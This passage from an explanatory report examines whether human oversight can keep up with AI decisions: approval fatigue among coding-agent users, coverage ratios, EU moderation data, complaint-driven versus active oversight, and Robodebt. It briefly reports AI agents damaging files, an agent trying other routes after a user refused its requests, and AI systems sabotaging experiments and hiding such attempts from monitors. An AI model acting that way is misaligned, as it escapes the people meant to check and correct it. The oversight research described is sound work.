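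The decline from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers who approve everything without reading may also get through more requests, and so make up more of those who reach the fiftieth. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some probably did not understand the commands. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people at work may do better. The company used the result to support a product that replaces manual approval, although it had earlier written that the automated check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

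Reports from ordinary users suggest the same mixture of fatigue and confusion. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. They judged that problems with users' review of the agent's requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of requests a session can otherwise involve. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed choice (some reports had both causes). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also means approving whatever code the script contains.

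These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people report the day an agent wiped their drive but not the many days when nothing happened. Zhong and colleagues also found faults in the model in 168 reports and faults in the software around it in 218, so user fatigue was seldom the only problem.

People who face too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. In the queueing model, these users keep *λ* low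 by preventing cases from arriving, and the agent's mistakes then reach their files unreviewed.

Software practitioners also give more ordinary reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that tool makers should not read them as a sign of growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit. In that situation, refusing takes more attention than approving and may achieve less.

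Part of the problem is how companies design agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers mostly measure an agent's success by its speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. A designer with those goals has little reason to limit demands on the user's attention, just as someone adding a reminder to a hospital's software has little reason to limit demands on the doctor's. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues ran computer simulations in which an expert's accuracy falls as workload rises. They found that passing some cases to the expert and leaving the rest to AI gave better results than passing on every case.

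### From one reviewer to an institution

Institutions face shorter delays than the one-reviewer model implies because they can pool their staff. Ten reviewers who each finish 10 cases a day and share a single queue of 95 daily arrivals are exactly as busy as one reviewer who receives 9.5. But under otherwise identical assumptions, the average time to a decision falls from two days to about a quarter of a day, because one long case no longer holds up everybody behind it. Delays still grow as arrivals approach the combined capacity of 100 cases a day, and at 99 the average is more than a full day. Pooling also works only if the reviewers can do one another's jobs, which is often untrue of specialists.

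An institution also has to keep up over years. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers what happens when the amount of AI output that people must review grows by a constant percentage *g* each year. If review capacity grows only by a fixed amount each year, the load eventually overtakes it, whatever the initial margin. If capacity grows by a percentage *h*, the load overtakes it only when *g* is greater than *h*, after

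*t* = ln(*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

years, where *s* is today's capacity divided by today's load. An office with twice the capacity it needs, a load growing by 30% a year and capacity growing by 10% would be full in about four years. Doubling its staff today would buy it about four more. Training and better tools have the same limitation if they raise capacity only once. The number of people who can claim a benefit limits the growth of appeals, so this argument applies less to the appeals office than to offices that review the output of AI agents, which can multiply much faster.

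Evidence about attention is harder to transfer to other settings. A doctor closes an alert in seconds, while a tribunal may spend hours on an appeal, with two parties pointing out what it has missed. The hospital and programming studies are probably a fair guide to jobs where staff screen a stream of short, mostly unimportant items, such as fraud alerts, but a much weaker guide to long reviews. It would be wrong to apply the 30% drop per reminder to the appeals office, though it seems safe to expect its staff to do worse if most of what they see is repetitive or useless.

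Institutions can protect their reviewers' attention by rotating staff, limiting how many cases each person handles, or declining cases. The Oversight Board decides only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, so it can examine them carefully, but the other people who appealed get no decision. Volunteers have fewer options. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, discovered this when they were flooded with reports of supposed security flaws.

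Institutions can also make overload worse in ways that studies of individual fatigue would miss. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed research on hospitals' digital systems and found no uniform effect on nurses' workload. Systems that cut out duplicate data entry or fitted local ways of working tended to help, while alerts that called for no action added to the burden. Nurses' own digital skills helped them adapt but could not make up for too few staff, poor training or unclear accountability. If the same is true of overseers of AI, choosing more conscientious reviewers will not make up for giving them too much to do.

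*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that where many AI agents interact, oversight could become saturated faster than people can intervene. The warning rests on reasoning, and the report does not measure how often this happens. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that too many requests for approval should either narrow what an AI agent may do or bring in a second approver, and that the system should record a named person against each approval. It accepts that this cannot guarantee how well that person evaluates a request. A second approver may also help less than hoped. If two people each caught dangerous commands at the rate of Anthropic's testers, independently of each other, they would together catch about 25% of them and use twice the reviewing time.

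Delay is also easier for outsiders to notice than inattention. They can see a backlog from the dates on the files, and the people waiting complain. When reviewers stop reading, the queue is short and the number of decisions looks good, so managers whose superiors judge them on waiting times have a reason to accept less careful work. If the reviewer who receives 9.5 cases a day starts to skim and can finish 12 a day instead of 10, the average time to a decision falls from two days to less than half a day, but that average doesn't show how many mistakes got through.

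## How can oversight capacity be measured against the volume of AI decisions?

Short waiting times can hide careless checking, so a better measure is the oversight gap, the difference between the checking that decisions require (the oversight demand) and the checking that people do. Chan and colleagues want companies to track this gap.

AI can change the demand for oversight as well as the capacity for it. Chan and colleagues, who write about AI companies' own research, give three reasons demand could rise: AI systems may make more errors than people, they may produce more work to check, and faster progress may raise the stakes of each decision. More capable systems could also make fewer errors, which would lower demand. If the benefits agency's system decides twice as many claims but makes mistakes half as often, the number of wrong decisions stays the same.

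### What organisations could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements. Five of them relate closely to oversight, and companies would have to supply most of the data because it comes from their internal work.

| Measurement | What a company would record | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as releasing a model, and how people oversaw it | Companies; governments, through confidential reports; outside groups, through surveys | Staff may play down AI's part |
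| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output and doing other work | Companies, possibly with software from outside groups | Hours don't show how hard people concentrated |
| Retrospective checks | Defects in a random selection of AI outputs, and when someone found them | Companies | Later checks can miss defects too |
| Incidents | Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment | Companies; governments, through confidential reports | AI systems may hide their attempts |
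| Permissions | Which actions AI may take with and without human approval | Companies | Practice may be looser than the written rules |

Retrospective checks take the most effort, but they come closest to measuring what reviewers miss. For each output, the company records whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, and whether someone found them during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. The benefits agency could similarly ask experienced officers to redo a random sample of 300 decisions that its appeals staff had already examined. If 12 were wrong, the appeals staff had missed errors in about 4% of the decisions they examined. A rise in that figure would reveal that staff were skimming cases, even if the queue stayed short.

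Companies can also test their overseers directly. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was similar. Such experiments measure what overseers can catch, but not how often AI systems attempt sabotage unprompted.

These measurements are more useful together. A company that installs better monitoring may record more incidents even if its AI systems behave no worse. Chan and colleagues would be more concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the defects in its work were both increasing.

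Outsiders may struggle to verify these figures, since a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it automates. Some of the figures are also commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest either sharing them only with auditors or governments, which would make them a club good, or publishing totals for the whole industry.

### The coverage ratio

A simple ratio compares the hours available for review with the hours needed:

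coverage = *H* / (*N* × *s* × *t*).

Coverage is *H* / (*N* × *s* × *t*), where *H* is the number of reviewer hours in a period, *N* the number of decisions, *s* the share of decisions that need review, and *t* the hours each review takes. Suppose the benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, 5% of them need review, and each review takes 10 hours. With 2,000 reviewer hours, coverage is 2,000 / (10,000 × 0.05 × 10), or 0.4. If managers move some of the reviewers to other work and only 1,500 hours remain, coverage falls to 0.3.

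If the ratio of review capacity to decisions that need review is below one, some of those decisions will not be reviewed properly. A ratio of exactly one is also too low, because queues form when reviewers are near full capacity. At 1.25, reviewers would be busy 80% of the time.

An organisation can count *H* and *N*, but it has to judge *s* and *t*. For example, a reviewer can spend two minutes or two hours on the same file. A published coverage ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the assumptions behind it.

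### Content moderation in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law, online platforms that remove or restrict a user's content must explain why to the user and send the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over a recent period of 180 days, or 21 million a day. Platforms made about 1.6 billion of these decisions (43%) fully automatically. Reviewing each of those for one minute would take 27 million hours.

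The database covers decisions, so the number of reviewers has to come from the platforms' own reports. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that platforms must state how many content moderators they use and distinguish their own staff from moderators who work for outside firms.

TikTok's figures are recent enough for a calculation. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives 3,738 human moderators for the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. That makes about 98 million automated removals. If each moderator spends 800 hours in half a year on reviewing, or about 31 hours a week, *H* is roughly 3 million hours. The 800 hours are an assumption, as are the shares and review times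 in this table:

| Share of automated removals that need review | Minutes per review | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.8 |
| All | 5 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 5 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.61 |

TikTok has nearly twice the staff it needs on the first set of assumptions and about a third of the staff it needs on the second. None of the four assumptions is absurd. A minute may be plenty to review an obvious advertisement for drugs, while a satirical video about a politician could easily take half an hour.

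All four ratios are probably too high, because moderators also made or confirmed most of the other six million removals, reviewed posts that they left up, and handled appeals. The number of decisions is also too low. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about the database, explains that platforms file a statement when they restrict content. If TikTok's software wrongly leaves a threat online, that decision appears neither in the database nor among the removals.

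Changes over time can be more informative than the level, provided that *s* and *t* stay the same. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators in the EU in the first half of 2024, so the number has fallen by 41% in two years. But in the first half of 2026, TikTok added 64 moderators and automated removals fell from about 105 million to 98 million, based on the late 2025 figures in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If *s* and *t* did not change, coverage rose by about 9%.

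Oversight did not necessarily improve by 9%. The total for late 2025 included comments for the first time, so it is comparable with the newer total only if that one includes them too. Coverage would also rise if TikTok's software became worse at spotting violations and therefore removed less.

Evidence on errors helps narrow down *s*. Mobile Marketing Reads reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in late 2025 were later confirmed as accurate. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million removals. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 210,000 hours, only about 7% of the moderators' time on the assumptions above, but the moderators don't know in advance which removals these are.

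Users' appeals identify some wrong decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions by platforms, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The error rate across all decisions may differ from 30%, because people are more likely to appeal against doubtful ones. The count of reversals also leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appealed against.

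Headcounts also leave out differences between reviewers, such as which languages they read. In 2024, Euronews found that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Spare German-speaking moderators are little help with a backlog in Estonian, so an EU-wide average can look adequate while some countries have almost no cover.

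Headcounts of AI regulators and AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI models) have similar limitations. Two institutes might each employ 100 people, but one might test models before release while the other can test them only afterwards. A regulator's total may also include lawyers, press officers and managers who never examine a system, and it doesn't show whether the regulator can order a company to change anything. Chan and colleagues, discussing AI companies, warn that headcounts can change because of funding cycles, the job market or a new strategy. A regulator that loses ten staff may have less capacity, or it may have bought software that does their work.

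### How much review AI agents need

Researchers can measure *s* by experimenting with AI agents. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much of an agent's work people would have to review to reach a chosen level of reliability. The agents audited medical records, for example to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen systems each gave a verdict, with a stated level of confidence, on 750 cases.

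The researchers then worked out what would happen if a clinician reviewed every verdict below a certain confidence level and the rest went through unread. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of verdicts that go through unread, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. They assumed that *h* was 90%. They chose each system's confidence level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that reliability was at least 76%.

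Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong than GPT-5.4's was. For an organisation with 10,000 such cases a month, the difference is 960 reviews a month.

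Even the better result leaves many mistakes. For every 100 cases Sonnet 5 handled, clinicians would review about 30 and get 27 right. About 11 of the 70 unreviewed cases would be wrong. The share of decisions that people must review to reach a target therefore differs from the share that need correcting, and an organisation that treats the two as equal will overestimate its coverage.

Among the other systems that passed, the share needing review ranged from 21.3% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave only five confidence levels. These percentages are rough because a system can only change its review load in steps. Chatrath and colleagues found that Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, even though it was equally accurate and its confidence was better ranked, because its nearest usable step overshot the target.

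At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of its cases. Much of that jump came from the method. When choosing confidence levels, the researchers added a safety margin of five percentage points to the target, so they were aiming for 90%, the most that their imagined clinicians could achieve.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases, so the results depend heavily on the assumed value of *h*. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who were right about 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would have needed about 81%. If an overloaded team got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail, even with both systems unchanged.

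Companies that already use agents tend to keep people closely involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular or trial use. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate the agents' work, used by 74% of 31 respondents.

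These figures describe how much oversight companies chose, which may be more or less than the agents needed. A person who steps in after ten steps may review the work thoroughly or just press a button. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so companies may now let them run longer.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a second AI model score each answer. They sent the low-scoring answers to experts, as in the medical experiment, and had people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Checking the random sample can catch an agent's confident mistakes, which a rule based on confidence alone would miss.

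Each review could take less time if reviewers knew where to look. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. Software that showed such evidence to reviewers could save them a lot of reading. However, an AI model labelled the logs, and the researchers looked only at failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions, in which case the software would mostly add false alarms.

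### Finding a fault and putting it right

A very low coverage ratio can be enough to discover a fault. Suppose that a fault affects 0.1% of an agency's decisions, and that reviewers recognise it whenever they see it. A randomly chosen decision has a 99.9% chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all *n* decisions in a random sample are free of it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that number must be no more than 0.05:

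*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 decisions are enough, and the total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula. (If the sample is a large part of the total, slightly fewer will do.) The number of people who need a remedy does depend on the total, as this table shows for reviews and remedies that take two hours each:

| Total decisions | Hours to review the sample | Decisions with the fault | Hours to remedy them |
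|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 6,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Reviewing 10 million decisions at two hours each would take 20 million hours. An office with 2,000 reviewer hours a month has 6,000 hours in three months, which gives a coverage ratio of 0.0003 if every decision needs review. The office could still find the fault in those three months, but it would then need ten months to deal with the people affected.

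Detection is close to non-rival because the same sample of decisions also protects any additional people who depend on the system, at no extra cost. Individual remedies, however, still take up reviewers' time. A government that funds only enough staff for sampling may detect every common fault and still leave most of the people harmed waiting for a remedy.

The agency may be able to shorten the repair if its records show which decisions the fault affected. It can then fix the system and rerun those claims, leaving officers to handle only the difficult ones. Without such records, finding all 10,000 cases could mean searching all 10 million.

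Real reviewers also miss things, so they need a larger sample. If they recognise the fault half the time, they need about 6,000 decisions for the same 95% chance of noticing it. If they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they would need about 22,000. A single bad decision may also look like a one-off. Three might be enough to suggest a pattern, but even if reviewers miss nothing, the sample has to contain about 6,300 decisions for a 95% chance of including at least three bad ones.

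The office can use a much smaller sample if it knows where to look. Suppose seasonal workers make 1% of all claims, and the fault affects 10% of theirs and nobody else's. It still affects 0.1% of claims overall, but a random sample of just 29 seasonal workers' claims has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. The office needs a reason to check seasonal workers first, which a complaint from one of them might provide.

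## Should overseers search for problems or wait for complaints?

The benefits office could find the fault in seasonal workers' claims by checking some of those claims itself, or it could wait for a worker to complain. Political scientists have debated this choice since the 1980s, mostly in studies of how the US Congress supervises government agencies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, the overseer inspects samples of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let affected people and groups watch the agency and raise complaints. According to Magazinnik's lecture notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a patrol might involve reading documents, commissioning studies or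 holding hearings. Alarms depend on access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and people's ability to act together.

When other scholars accused Congress of neglecting oversight, McCubbins and Schwartz replied that its members sensibly preferred alarms. Their argument assumed that legislators seek to claim credit and avoid blame because they want to be re-elected. A patrol may spend weeks on matters no voter cares about, while an alarm alerts a legislator to a problem that somebody already wants fixed. Alarms also shift the burden of monitoring to interest groups. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, the two also argued that the goals in many laws are so vague that legislators can hardly recognise a violation until someone complains.

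| | Police patrol | Fire alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for problems | The overseer's staff | Affected people and groups |
| Who pays for looking | The overseer | The people and groups who watch and complain |
| Who pays for checking a reported problem | The overseer | The overseer |
| What it tends to miss | Problems outside the sample | Problems that nobody notices or can afford to report |

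Waiting for complaints saves the overseer time, but it doesn't always save time for society as a whole. Suppose that 300 seasonal workers each spend eight hours contesting the same fault before anyone repairs it. That is 2,400 hours of their time, none of which appears in the office's budget. If the office had known to look at seasonal workers, it could have found the fault in 58 hours by checking 29 of their claims. If it had no idea where to look, it would have needed 6,000 hours to check a random sample of about 3,000 claims, and waiting for complaints would have taken less time overall.

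A person who raises an alarm also helps people who did nothing. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) say that voters who take the trouble to follow what politicians do likewise supply a public good, and other voters can free-ride on it.

Congress patrols more than the 1984 argument might suggest. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite several studies showing that its committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Some of this oversight is a response to alarms, so the two methods are hard to separate in practice.

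### Whether to believe an alarm

People who raise alarms usually want something, and may mislead the overseer to get it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem. An agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature doesn't know whether it would be better or worse than the existing one. An informed outsider does know, and tells the legislature "better" or "worse", but may be lying. With probability *v*, someone else then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied incurs a penalty *t*.

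A simplified version shows when lying is worthwhile. If a successful lie is worth *G* to the outsider, and a lie works only when nobody exposes it, lying pays when

(1 − *v*) × *G* > *v* × *t*.

If *G* = 40, *t* = 100 and the truth comes out half the time, a lie brings an expected gain of 20 and an expected penalty of 50, so the outsider has no reason to lie. If the truth comes out only a fifth of the time, the expected gain is 32 and the expected penalty is 20, so the outsider does better by lying. A legislature that hears "worse" can therefore conclude that either the message is true or the outsider stood to gain enough to risk the penalty.

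Lupia and McCubbins found four things that can make an alarm informative: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will verify the message, an outsider who wants much the same as the legislature, and costly action. Costly action helps because people seldom spend much on something trivial. In most cases, none of the four is necessary on its own, but if all are missing, the legislature learns nothing.

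Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, accepted Lupia and McCubbins's general model but doubted the example they used to illustrate it. In their example, the groups raising alarms hold views between those of the legislature and the agency. Bawn argued that in regulation these groups are the winners and losers from a decision, so their views are usually more extreme than either. Shared preferences will therefore rarely make an alarm credible. Bawn also distinguished organised groups, which have expertise and a reputation to protect, from unorganised ones, which have to spend effort just to understand what the agency is doing. The supplier of the benefits agency's AI system is organised, but most claimants are not.

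Even honest complaints are one-sided. Cameron and Gordon discuss a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but not when the official wrongly grants it. They compare these clients to students, who complain about unexpectedly low marks but never about unexpectedly high ones. If overseers looked only at complaints, an agency could eliminate nearly all complaints by approving every claim. Overseers need another way to find wrongful approvals, and the obvious one is to check a sample.

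Cameron and Gordon also describe research on judges who dissent to alert a higher court to a bad decision. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention. This resembles alert fatigue, although the court is making a reasonable judgement about who is warning it.

### What an alarm needs

Even a valid complaint has to reach someone who can act on it. The person harmed must notice the harm, trace it to the system, have the means to complain, and get a hearing. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 decisions. If half of the people affected notice, a fifth of those suspect the system, a quarter of those complain, and the office has time for 40% of the complaints, it examines 100 cases, or 1%. These shares are invented, but real losses would also multiply from step to step. A hundred cases should be plenty to expose the fault, but if any one of the shares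 were zero, the office would examine none.

People notice when an AI system stops their benefits, but they are much less likely to notice when one never shows them a job advertisement. Some harms are visible only in statistics, even to people who know that the system got their own case wrong. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 500 of 5,000 claims from men and 600 of 5,000 claims from women. None of the 600 women can tell whether she is one of the extra 100. If one in 20 of the people wrongly refused complains, there will be 25 complaints from men and 30 from women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. If reviewers examined all 10,000 claims, they would find the full gap of 100, and chance would produce one at least that large only about once in 700 times.

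Claimants have difficulty tracing a harmful refusal to an AI system because the letter may not mention AI, or may be signed by an official who followed the system's recommendation. They may blame the official or assume that the refusal was correct. Telling them that AI was involved helps, but it doesn't explain what went wrong.

Complaining takes effort, so small losses often go unreported, even when they add up to a large one. If a faulty system underpays 100,000 people by €15 each, it withholds €1.5 million in total, but hardly anyone will spend a day recovering €15. People who are ill, or who don't write the official language well, may leave much larger sums unclaimed.

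For complainants to be heard, an office needs to compare their complaints as well as answer them. Otherwise it can resolve 50 complaints one at a time without anyone noticing that they all have the same cause. It also needs the authority to change the system, or at least a way to make the people with that authority listen.

### How the alarms failed in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from 526,000 benefit recipients. It shows that waiting for complaints can fail even when people can easily notice that a system has affected them.

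Tracing the fault was harder. To someone with irregular earnings, a debt based on averaged income looked like an accusation that they had hidden income. Anyone who knew how the department had calculated the debt could see the mistake, but many people did not know this. Complaining was also difficult, because people had to prove what they had earned, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

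Some people managed all of this, and the tribunal agreed with them. Carney, whose later study is the source of the 526,000 figure, ruled against an averaged debt in March 2017 as a member of the tribunal. The clearest failure came at the last step, when the department disregarded the tribunal's rulings.

In November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt the scheme had based on averaged income was not lawful. This was two years and eight months after Carney's ruling. The argument had hardly changed, but this time a public court made the order and the government could not quietly ignore it.

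Overseers who search for problems can still miss them if they ask the wrong question. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate without waiting for an individual complaint, examined the scheme in 2017. The report called for clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not conclude that the averaging was unlawful.

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI in the modern sense. Computers matched tax records with benefit records, did a division and sent out demands, and nothing in the system learned from data. Its central fault can therefore be described in one sentence, which may not be possible for a fault in a machine-learning model. Tracing the harm would probably be a bigger obstacle with AI than it was with Robodebt.

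### Patrols under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, which use AI to recommend and remove content, to search for problems. Every year, they must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also pay for an independent audit. This moves the cost of searching to the company being inspected, but it also makes the auditor depend on that company for its fee.

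At least one auditor has been willing to displease its client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, saying that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated rating also shows the limits of an audit, since FTI can report a problem every year but can't order Pornhub to fix it.

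Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the law and do not establish whether users are safe. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear whether that covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without the total, nobody can work out how many TikTok missed. The reports are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a tool that lets AI assistants search them. The tool saves reading time, but it matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that describes the same risk in different terms.

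The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, has begun to test their assessments against outside evidence. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, reviews the Commission's recent cases for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for strict enforcement. In preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many children that young use its services. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined, for example, whether Temu's own recommendation system promoted illegal products.

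In the Meta case, the overseers' search for problems depended on information from outside the company. If a platform writes the assessment and supplies the data, an inspector may find only what the platform has already noticed. Researchers and complainants can supply what is missing, so overseers who search for problems may need their reports as well.

### Complaints written by AI

AI has made complaints much easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes a search of 12 countries for public services strained by a surge in requests that officials or reputable sources attributed to AI. The search found 84 cases, ten of them involving complaints to regulators. Requests had become more numerous in 60% of the cases and longer or more complex in 90%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed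 AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these surges. Some began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and officials can more easily recognise AI in a long letter than in a short form. But the researchers included only surges that someone had publicly blamed on AI, so they probably missed some. They judge the strain so far to be moderate.

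News reports from 2026 are consistent with this, though they mostly rely on officials' impressions. Ireland's data protection regulator now advises people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). In Wales, one council has changed its complaints policy (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*), and another has noticed more complaints probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Local government lawyers say that complaints that used to fill two pages are now often ten times longer, according to BriefTea's summary of Guardian reporting, *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*. Few of these complaints seem to be about AI systems, but a complaint about an AI decision often has to go through the same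 office.

The length of appeal letters alone can use up a lot of capacity. In the earlier example, an appeal took ten hours, including one hour of reading. If the letters become ten times longer and staff read them at the same speed, each appeal takes 19 hours, and an office with 2,000 hours a month can handle 105 appeals instead of 200. Staff can skim the letters or use AI to summarise them, but then they may overlook the paragraph that matters.

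Complaints that take little effort to make can still have merit. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) argues that modern states ration demand through procedures that are hard to use, often by design. AI helps people past that barrier, including people with good cases who would once have given up. In terms of the four conditions for an alarm, more people can now complain, but fewer of them may get a hearing.

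The overseer also learns less from each complaint, because a complaint that took a day to write showed that the matter was important to the person, while one written in a few minutes with a chatbot shows much less. The overseer can also check a smaller share of them. If a regulator can check 200 complaints a month and complaints rise from 400 to 1,000, the chance of a check falls from 50% to 20%. In the example based on Lupia and McCubbins's model, that is enough to make lying worthwhile. Penalties won't solve the whole problem, because someone who submits a legal argument invented by a chatbot may believe it.

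Governments can respond quickly by charging fees or limiting the number of requests. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and warn that such measures most affect people who are poorer or less comfortable with technology. Fees may therefore deter complaints from some of the people whom a faulty system is most likely to harm, and limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent 4,000-page letters.

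A rise in complaints can also stop patrols, because the same investigators usually handle both. Suppose the benefits office spends 1,700 of its 2,000 hours on 170 appeals and the other 300 on checking 150 randomly chosen decisions. Thirty more appeals would take up all the time set aside for checking. Managers will probably drop the checks, because only the appeals have claimants waiting for them. The office would then have no way to discover the 100 extra wrong refusals among women, which complaints could not reveal.

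Cutting the checks to save time can create more work, even for the appeals staff. If one fault in the system causes 20 appeals a month, the office spends 200 hours a month handling them. If a 300-hour search finds the fault, the office recovers those hours about six weeks after the agency repairs it.

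## Does everyone have to contribute, or is one good overseer enough?

A benefits agency that stops its random checks may be relying on someone else to find faults in its AI model. If ten agencies rent the same model from one supplier, any of them could find a fault, and so could a regulator or a university. Whether relying on others is sensible depends on how the overseers' efforts combine. For some tasks, one competent overseer can protect everyone, but for others a single careless one can undo the work of the rest.

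### Three aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the way separate contributions combine into the total available to all. Economists usually assumed that contributions add up. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer compared that rule with two others, and came back to them in a short correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985). If *xᵢ* is the effort of party *i* and *X* is the total, then efforts of 2, 5 and 8 combine like this:

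| Rule | Formula | Total | Whose extra unit raises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = Σ*xᵢ* | 15 | Anyone's |
| Weakest link | *X* = min *xᵢ* | 2 | Only that of the party at 2 |
| Best shot | *X* = max *xᵢ* | 8 | Only that of the party at 8 |

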